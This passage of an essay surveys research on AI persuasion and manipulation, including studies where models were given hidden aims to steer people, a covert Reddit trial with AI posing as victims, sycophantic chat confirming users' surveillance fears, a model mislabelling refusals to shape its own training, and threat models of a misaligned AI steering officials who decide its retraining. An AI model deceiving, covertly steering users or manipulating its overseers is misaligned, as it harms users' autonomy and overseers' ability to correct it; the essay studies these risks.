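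But the prompt told the model about those consequences, and each labelling decision was separate. Anthropic's training may also have encouraged the preference for refusing harmful requests. The result doesn't show that a model carries its own plan from one conversation to the next, which many accounts of AI takeover assume. An agent with such a plan might give someone good advice for months to exploit their trust later in an unrelated matter, and none of these cases involved anything like that.

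## How far AI systems move people in experiments

An agent that picks its messages for their effect on people does little harm if the messages don't work. The third condition, effect, requires people to change what they believe or do and not later correct the change. Researchers can measure such changes quite directly by asking volunteers for an opinion, randomly assigning them to talk to an AI system or do something else, and then asking again.

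Many of these experiments measure opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 and report how much further the average moved than in a control group. An average rise of 12 points could mean that everybody moved by 12, or that three people in ten moved by 40 and the rest didn't move.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these experiments. They tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, across 707 political issues, to find out which features of a chatbot make it persuasive. Extra training for persuasiveness increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. For example, a chatbot that would otherwise move people by 8 points could move them by about 12 with the best training, or about 10 with the best instructions.

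Model size and personalisation mattered less. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, Hackenburg says training can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as huge commercial ones. If so, restricting access to the largest models would do little to limit persuasion.

The successful methods worked by getting models to state more facts, or what looked like facts. According to the University of Oxford, the density of checkable claims accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between models. But the researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One possible reason is that a model that has to keep producing relevant facts runs out of true ones. A developer who trains a chatbot only to persuade may therefore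 get falsehoods without asking for them, as El and Zou did with their sales pitches.

The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages that AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that results may differ partly because researchers personalise messages in different ways. A small average effect of personalisation would fit o3's success in MindGames with people it had hardly questioned, but it could also hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

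### Against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot can be more persuasive than other chatbots but less persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with expert humans in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 volunteers, mostly about UK policies. The volunteers didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI system. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

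To find skilled human persuaders, the researchers held a tournament for 1,154 people and took 87 of the best performers. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters practised against it, studied what it would have said in their place, and tried again.

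| Persuader | Average shift compared with control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

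The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Tripling the number of claims went with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. If that pattern continued, a system would need about 74 claims to gain the next 2.6 points, and few readers would read them all.

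The rules of the experiment also slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The debaters wrote only about 34 words a minute, far slower than people speak, so a good talker might do better face to face. The human persuaders were also strangers to the volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may not have the same advantage over a friend or a family doctor.

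Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, 2,782 of the volunteers rated the policies again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. So it is hard to change someone's political views permanently in 15 minutes. But an agent that needs a client's approval within a few days doesn't need the effect to last for months.

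### Signatures and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, which requires more of them than choosing a different number on a scale. In the study, 14,779 adults in the UK chatted with an AI for about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to give a name and an email address on a separate website. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

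The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study. In the second, which tested strategies for getting people to act, the share rose by 19.7 points, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other petition experiments and found that these effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of other methods, including in-person canvassing.

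The conversations that changed opinions most didn't produce the most petition signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting them to sign. This is likely because opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one study and eight strategies in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

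A safety test that measures only opinions could rank systems in the wrong order. An agent that needs a person's approval can also get it more easily if the person is already inclined to give it, because the agent then has to overcome only hesitation.

In the study with canvassers and debaters, the researchers also gave volunteers a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. When the volunteers received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. These are small sums, and a signature is a small commitment, so neither study shows that AI could talk people into a large sacrifice.

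### Manipulative tactics

Whereas the policy debates mostly tested arguments, Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The volunteers discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal without the techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group instead read information cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, the volunteers gave their opinions again and decided whether to act on them, which in one task involved money.

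The model changed people's beliefs and behavior, though the results varied by topic and country. A reassuring result for health advice in one country may therefore not hold for financial advice in another. Using manipulative techniques more often didn't reliably make the model more successful.

If people who chatted with the model changed their minds more than people who read cards, the conversation itself may be the reason, since conversation usually persuades people better than fixed text. Comparing the groups who chatted with the model under its two sets of instructions better isolates the effect of the techniques, because both groups had a conversation.

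Sabour, Liu and colleagues also found little benefit from special tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they asked 233 people to make imaginary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. A neutral adviser tried to help, a second secretly aimed to promote a worse option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

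The advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds that people preferred the worse option by between 5 and 8. If 10% of people would prefer the worse option after neutral advice, the odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by five gives 5 to 9, which means about 36% of people would prefer it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the actual shifts were as large as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. But the researchers found no clear evidence that the adviser with the extra tactics was more effective overall.

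The petition study fits this pattern. Its eight strategies, which ranged from stirring up moral outrage to helping people plan when they would sign, raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points, so even the least effective worked well. Models may need little instruction in such tactics because they have learned them from human writing. A developer who only counts known tactics in messages could therefore miss a chatbot that persuades people effectively without them.

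### Advisers with a hidden preference

Most people found the advisers helpful despite the bad advice. In the financial decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic, 87% of people called the adviser with a hidden aim helpful, as did 79% of those whose adviser also had the special tactics, compared with 98% for the neutral adviser. Asking users whether an adviser is helpful would therefore give only a weak warning of a hidden aim.

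The researchers call their findings preliminary because the decisions were hypothetical and low-stakes. One of the worse options was a product that didn't exist, which a real shopper would discover when trying to order it.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts with experience in working out causes from data to assess an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. The analysts had to make four choices of method, such as whether large farms should count for more than small ones, and then recommend expanding the programme or ending it. Each decision had two defensible options. A coin flip decided which one the agent favoured, and the analysts didn't know that it had been told to favour either.

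The agent's instructions were not to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study. The analysts still chose the method the agent favoured 86% of the time. Changing which method the agent favoured therefore raised the share of analysts choosing a given method from about 14% to about 86%, a difference of 72 percentage points. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that analysts who had already taken the opposite side switched to the agent's side in 60% of cases.

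The agent was less successful when it argued directly for expanding or ending the programme. Its preference moved the analysts' recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But its preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The choice of method affected how well the programme seemed to work, which largely determined what the analysts recommended. The AI reviewer influenced the manager in a similar way.

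Few of the analysts acknowledged this influence. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright adds that six analysts guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, and that none suspected a coin flip.

It is less clear that the analysts acted unreasonably. When both options are defensible, accepting a competent colleague's preference does little harm, and the analysts had no experience of farming that might have given them their own views. The agent was also useful. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The study was small, and its authors registered their plan of analysis only after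 17 people had started, but neither problem is likely to explain an effect as large as 72 points.

As with the mortgage adviser that followed a coin toss, the danger comes from many people using the same model. If a hundred teams used it to choose a method, about 86 might choose the same one, and readers of their reports would take this for agreement among experts. Herdagdelen and colleagues worry that this could also happen in AI safety research. Human auditors would be a much less independent check on an AI system if they used a copy of it to choose their methods.

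### Persuading people of false things

The analysts' agent argued only for reasonable options. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can persuade people of false things just as well as true ones. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and most of the theories were false. Each person then talked to an AI that argued for or against the theory. The researchers told most of the models that lying was allowed.

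| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

On average, arguing for the truth gave these models no consistent advantage. People even rated GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them. One reason may be that participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the AI that argued for the theory was agreeing with them.

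The truth did have an advantage in two other ways. In the experiment with the unprotected GPT-4o, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. The case against a theory also had more effect on what people would say in public. It lowered the share who would post in support of their theory on social media by 24 percentage points, while the case for it from Claude or Grok raised that share by about 9 points, a rise that may be due to chance. The posts were only an exercise, because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories.

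People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to move. Political views and age made no reliable difference. The experiment had no control group that skipped the persuasive conversation, but earlier work with the same method found almost no change in people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. The results may not apply to firm believers or sceptics, since everyone in the study started out unsure.

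### Good arguments and unnoticed influence

Some of these effects would probably persist even if people knew exactly what was happening. In the policy debates, the effects came from open argument. Volunteers could see that their partner was arguing for one side, so a warning that the partner wanted to persuade them would have added little. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that people find a message about as persuasive when it is labelled as AI-written.

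However, the arguments only had to look good, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. The volunteers could recognise an attempt to persuade them, but they couldn't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. The same was true of people who talked to an AI about conspiracies.

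Sabour and colleagues' result depends much more on people not noticing the adviser's aim. Someone who knew the adviser was trying to sell them an inferior fitness tracker would have little reason to follow its advice. The analysts' case falls in between. The agent's arguments were honest, so they might have been just as convincing from an open advocate. But an analyst who knew that the agent's side was chosen by coin toss would have had a good reason to ask for the other side's arguments.

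The petition study doesn't show whether hiding the AI's aim affected the results. The researchers told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade people, and they didn't compare it with an AI that admitted this.

### Instructions to be accurate

Telling the model to be accurate is one of the simplest protections. Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4o this instruction and repeated their experiment with 818 people. When the model argued against a conspiracy theory, it lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before, but when it argued for one, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%.

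The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't do so, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.6, belief in the other 85.2% must have risen by about 7.8 points:

0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

Weaker arguments reduced the effect from 11.9 points to 7.8, accounting for a little over half of the improvement. The rest came from the model abandoning its task.

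The remaining 7.8 points illustrate that true statements can mislead. Even the conversations with the most accurate claims increased belief in conspiracies. A fact-checker who checks each claim in such a conversation separately may find nothing wrong.

Developers can also build this restraint into a model. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. People's belief in the theory fell by 14 points after talking to it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, however, attempted the task in 88 to 97% of conversations.

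This protection depends on whoever writes the instructions or trains the model. It would help a developer whose chatbot exaggerates because doing so wins customers. It would do less against an agent that has already learned to mislead people when honesty doesn't work, since such an agent might also ignore an instruction to be accurate.

### Correction afterwards

Corrections can also reverse these changes in belief. After the conversations that promoted conspiracies, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and another copy of the model refuted its false claims. With the unprotected GPT-4o, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

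These were ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, covered each false claim, and was made by the people who had arranged the deception. Outside an experiment, someone first has to notice that something is wrong. A correction also can't undo what a person has already done. A client who learns about the early repayment charge after signing for the mortgage still has the expensive loan.

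### Labels on tactics

A warning during the conversation could arrive in time. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that labels manipulative tactics as they appear. They began with 12 interviews and an early version that labelled messages containing any of 17 tactics, such as flattery or false scarcity, and grouped the tactics into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. Users could open a label to see which words had triggered it and what hidden aim they might serve. A separate panel listed all detected tactics, but hardly anyone used it because it held too much information, so the researchers removed it and kept the labels on individual messages.

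In a later test of the interface, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. People who saw the labels moved 78% less towards that objective than people who talked to the same kind of AI without them, and they rated the AI as less ethical and less reliable.

This is a large reduction, but the test favoured the labels. The researchers had built the manipulative AI, so they knew there was something to find. An ordinary chatbot is honest most of the time, and if labels often flagged its harmless messages, people could learn to ignore the labels or to distrust good advice. The experiment compared only people who were talking to a manipulative AI, so it can't show how much good advice people would reject because of the labels. Smith and colleagues also note that disclosure alone can backfire. In some earlier studies, people felt more pressure to follow advice after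 learning that the adviser was biased.

Labels for flattery and scarcity also wouldn't have helped the analysts, because their agent argued honestly. According to 凤凰网, the researchers suggest that agents should present the best arguments for both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Presenting both sides would at least show the analyst there is a choice. Asking first may not be enough, because analysts who had already taken a side still switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed.

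## Whether the effects carry over to ordinary life

The volunteers in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes with a chatbot, often for pay. According to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), AISI acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from consenting, paid adults, so it can't show how well a chatbot holds attention when nobody is paying people to listen. Sceptics think much of the danger disappears when people are free to ignore the chatbot. Their case is strong for messages to strangers but weaker for an assistant that someone already consults every day.

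### Attention, vigilance and rival messages

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that shifting a view the person already holds is harder still. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are less gullible than many fear. They judge what they hear by what they already believe and how much they trust the source, which is one reason propaganda and advertising often achieve little.

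Rival messages can cancel each other out. If two candidates use equally good chatbots, and each chatbot moves voters 3 points toward its candidate, the net effect is roughly zero. Effects also fade. According to Faisal, one AISI experiment moved attitudes by 9.4 points on average, and 3 to 4 points of that shift (36 to 42%) remained a month later. In the study with debaters and canvassers, much less remained after 5 to 10 months.

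In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what it costs to get a voter's attention. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it, and most experiments measure only the second step. In their experiments, with more than 10,000 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos and real campaign advertisements. For example, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points.

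Including the cost of reaching voters, the published estimate, which Simon quotes, is $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate assumes that a campaign can get voters into conversations at a reasonable price, and that those voters respond much as the volunteers did. Suppose a campaign pays $6.50 for each voter who completes a conversation, and 13 in every 100 of them change their minds. Each persuaded voter then costs $6.50 / 0.13 = $50. If voters outside a study were persuaded half as often, the cost would be $100, the same as for traditional campaigning.

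Chen and colleagues add that campaigns can expand traditional methods much more easily than conversations with a model. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may argue better, but that won't help persuade voters who never start a conversation with them.

### Little trace in the 2026 elections

If persuasion beyond expert level were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them and found very little. Campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing caused by the advertisements should have favoured Republicans.

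Some campaigns used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which amounts to 170 to 340 long conversations per 100,000 voters. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT also had little reach. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, many operations had ChatGPT write the replies.

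Tadepalli concludes that the studies measure "easy-mode persuasion", in which people volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source. His evidence strongly suggests that AI can't yet swing elections at will, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. For example, the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. OpenAI can also report only the operations it discovers, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to discover.

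Most of the midterm spending also went to one-way messages. Simon notes that in the large British experiment with 19 models, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than static messages, so an advertisement has about a third less effect than a conversation, even on people who pay attention to it. Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, and leaves open what an AI could do if it controlled a platform's recommendations.

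### Low ability or few opportunities?

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for Forethought, Linch (2026) tried to combine the evidence from experiments and from ordinary life in one estimate. The estimate puts current AI between the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. The experiments alone would suggest professional level or above, but Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have outside the lab.

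Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The experiments test only how well a system changes someone's mind in a short typed conversation, while Linch also counts building relationships, capturing attention and influencing whole populations. A system that excels at the first skill could still be poor at the others.

Small effects in ordinary life could also reflect either a lack of skill or a lack of opportunity. The campaign chatbot had a reply rate of only 1.7%, so its results don't show much about how persuasive it could be when people do engage with it. If AI systems have had little influence because they lack skill, that will change only as they improve, but if they have lacked opportunities, their influence could grow without any improvement as people bring them more of their decisions.

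### The covert trial on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested whether GPT-4o could change the minds of people who had not signed up for an experiment. They secretly used accounts to post its comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can publicly credit a commenter who changes their mind. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds often enough to rank at the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

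Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The trial came to light in 2025. After a public outcry, the researchers dropped the study and never published it, so the reported success has not gone through the checks that published research normally receives.

Linch argues that the deception makes the trial more realistic, because an AI system that wanted to cause harm would also lie. Linch also compares the result with an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o's arguments on similar questions reached only about the 78th percentile, and takes this as a sign that laboratory tests can understate what a model can do. That comparison is shaky because OpenAI had asked contractors to rate how persuasive the arguments were, and Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely match how much a message actually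 persuades people.

The trial also doesn't address the attention problem, because people on r/ChangeMyView ask for opposing arguments and expect to read them. Some of them may also have accepted an argument only because it seemed to come from a victim's own experience, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the arguments themselves.

### Four weeks with the same chatbot

Most experiments on persuasion involve a single conversation, but people return to the same assistant for months. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied the effects of repeated use. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They produced five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting the model's internal activity. The warm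 ones joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user. They randomly assigned each person to a version, to personal or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. They reported more sadness each week when the conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with warmer versions. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

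About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this happened to one more person in every 23 with the warm versions than with the cold ones, and to one more in every 11 when the warm versions also discussed personal topics. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

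The results on personal topics matter most for influence. People who discussed their own lives said they relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics did, for instance by acting on its advice. The gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Those who discussed their own lives also became more comfortable sharing personal information. Whether the chatbot had memory mostly made no difference, perhaps because the warm versions made people feel remembered even when the chatbot had no record of them.

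The one clear change in belief was that, after a month with a warm version, people were about 5 points more inclined to think AI is actually conscious. A single conversation had no such effect.

These results are easy to overinterpret. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but that the evidence falls short of true attachment or addiction. Some bonds are evidently strong. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when the companion's personality changed. But for the third condition, effect, what the bond is called matters less than whether it makes people follow bad advice.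 Kirk and colleagues didn't test that, since their measure of reliance was self-reported.

### Signs of harm in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025. They looked for the risk that the user would form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

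Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users that their suspicions of organised surveillance were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. It rarely invented facts. Usually, users asked for agreement, received it, and built on it.

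The researchers looked for signs of actual harm as well as the risk of it. They found signs of harm involving false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%. Some users regretted messages that Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on false beliefs, for example by ending a relationship, still held those beliefs at the end of the conversation.

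Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people may not notice the harm or may never return to mention it. But misclassification could make them too high. If Claude wrongly flagged such signs in one conversation in 2,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The study also lacks a comparison group. Someone who already believed in a conspiracy might have ended the relationship anyway, or found agreement on an internet forum.

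The conversations don't show that Claude chose its words to bring about any of this. But users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to others, so training on such ratings could reinforce the pattern, as it may have with the GPT-4o update. Among the conversations users rated, the share that were risky also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

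### What the lawsuits allege

The most serious claims come from lawsuits. Kirk and colleagues mention suits that followed the deaths of young users, and link them to the concern that AI models put continued engagement ahead of safety. Saved conversations can show what a chatbot wrote to someone, but it is much harder to show that the person would otherwise have lived, or that training for engagement produced those words. A complaint gives one side's account of all three, so the lawsuits are evidence of what may have happened and what to investigate, but they don't add to what researchers have measured.

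Studies of average users can't refute them either, because a chatbot could leave 2,000 typical adults unharmed and still be dangerous to someone in a crisis. Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample of the general population and monitored participants' welfare throughout. They say recent reports of mental health crises point to ways vulnerable users could come to explicit harm.

### An adviser people already consult

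Suppose the client has used her money assistant every day for a year. It has helped her with tax forms and bills, and she has told it about her debts and her divorce. Now she asks it which of two pensions to choose. The obstacles that the sceptics cite seem different in her case than in a campaign that texts strangers.

She opened the conversation herself, so the assistant has her attention. She probably has no settled view on the pensions. In that respect she resembles the analysts who usually adopted the method their agent favoured. She hears no rival message, because the other pension company doesn't know she is asking. It also matters less if the effect fades, because it only has to last until she signs.

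An assistant can also raise the same topic repeatedly. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift remains after a month. With one conversation a month, the total shift would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. This assumes that later conversations are as persuasive as the first, which they may not be.

Vigilance is the hardest obstacle to judge. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI's opinion was fixed, so they saw no point in arguing. But Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasion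 between a chatbot that said it was human and one that said it was an AI. Their subject was immigration, and people may have cared enough about it to argue with anyone.

Mercier's argument could also support either side. If people judge a source by its record, a year of good advice gives the client a reason to trust the assistant, as the students in the trivia experiment trusted theirs after ten mostly accurate rounds. But over that year she also learns what it gets wrong, and this kind of learning may be why frequent users were harder to persuade in Costello and colleagues' experiments. Her trust in its advice on tax forms also may not extend to its advice on how to vote.

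The failure of AI persuasion in the midterms is weak evidence about the client, because those systems had to win attention from people who didn't want to give it. Nobody has shown that long-term users would follow a biased assistant in an important decision, though Kirk and colleagues' results on reliance make this more plausible.

### Field data that would settle it

A company could test this directly. It would ask users to agree in advance that, at some point in the next few months, their assistant may favour one of two equally good options, such as two savings accounts with the same terms. A coin toss would decide which option the assistant favoured. The company would record which account people opened, tell them about the coin toss, and ask whether they were still content. Unlike in the Reddit trial, users would have consented, and the test couldn't leave anyone much worse off.

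The test would compare people who had used the assistant daily for a year, new users, and people who received the same arguments in an unsolicited message. If about half would choose either account without any influence, roughly 10,000 people for each side of the coin would be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. A company with millions of users could run an experiment of that size more easily than a university could. If long-standing users chose the account the coin had picked no more often than people who got the unsolicited message, the sceptics would be right about advisers as well as advertisements. If they chose it much more often, short experiments with strangers would underestimate the effect. Warning participants in advance might make them all more careful, so a small difference would be less conclusive than a large one.

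Researchers have combined field data with a trial before. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents a joint project with the MIT Media Lab that paired a report on ChatGPT use with a randomised trial.

A harm that affects one person in 2,000 would appear in only about five people out of 10,000, too few to separate from chance. To detect harms this rare, researchers would have to follow a much larger group for months and find out what people did after they closed the app. Sharma and colleagues couldn't do this because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. In their data, a user who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again would look the same as one who ignored it.

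## Threat models: how influence could become catastrophic

None of the harms measured so far comes close to a catastrophe. A client who follows biased pension advice loses money, and an analyst who adopts an agent's favoured method writes a somewhat different report. The fourth condition, reach, requires that what people do next has grave consequences. That could happen if the people an AI system influences hold unusual power, if there are very many of them, or if a dispute between AI systems and people turns violent. Of the five threat models that describe how, three involve AI systems with aims of their own and two could happen without any plan.

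### A few people in decisive positions

Suppose an AI system has a lasting aim that its developers don't share, and it advises the few people who decide how much access it gets, whether to retrain it and which safety findings to act on. The source of harm is that aim, and the channel is the system's everyday advice. Reach is the easiest condition to meet, because these people's jobs already give them power over the system, as the rules of Yudkowsky's game did for the gatekeeper. Selection is the hardest, because no known incident has involved an AI system that carried its own plan from one conversation to the next.

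*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it will usually be in people's interest to trust what such a system tells them, so its influence would not resemble a salesman working on a reluctant official. The danger then depends on whether people notice that one piece of advice is off, and whether they look into it.

A busy official might well not notice if a system occasionally gave her harmful recommendations. Suppose it gives her 1,000 recommendations a year, five of them harmful, and she checks 50 at random. She has only about a 23% chance of checking any of the harmful ones, and each check that finds nothing gives her another reason to trust the rest. She would do much better to use her 50 checks on decisions in which the system has something to gain.

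Bengio and colleagues list an experiment in which 108 people did realistic tasks with 40,000-word documents and money at stake. An AI system that was trying to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 percentage points in half an hour, which is a large effect on people who had a reason to be careful. But the researchers gave the system this goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system would develop it on its own.

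Early evidence of this threat would be advice that changes when the system's own future depends on the decision. Researchers could ask a model to assess two safety reports that are identical except that one is about that model and the other is about a competitor's. Claude Opus 4.8's mislabelling of refusals, which depended on how the labels would affect later training, is a mild example of what they might find.

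One objection is that rulers and chief executives have always had advisers with private agendas, and cope by listening to rival advisers. It is hard to name a catastrophic decision that an AI adviser could persuade them to make but a skilled human one could not. Developers may also restrict what their models say on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are safe.

The objection holds as long as decision-makers can follow the arguments and their advisers are independent. If an official's whole staff consults the same system, their advice may all come from that one source. Restrictions on the big questions may not be enough either. In the coin-flip study, the agent had little success arguing for a recommendation directly, but it largely determined the recommendation through earlier choices of method.

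### Many willing helpers

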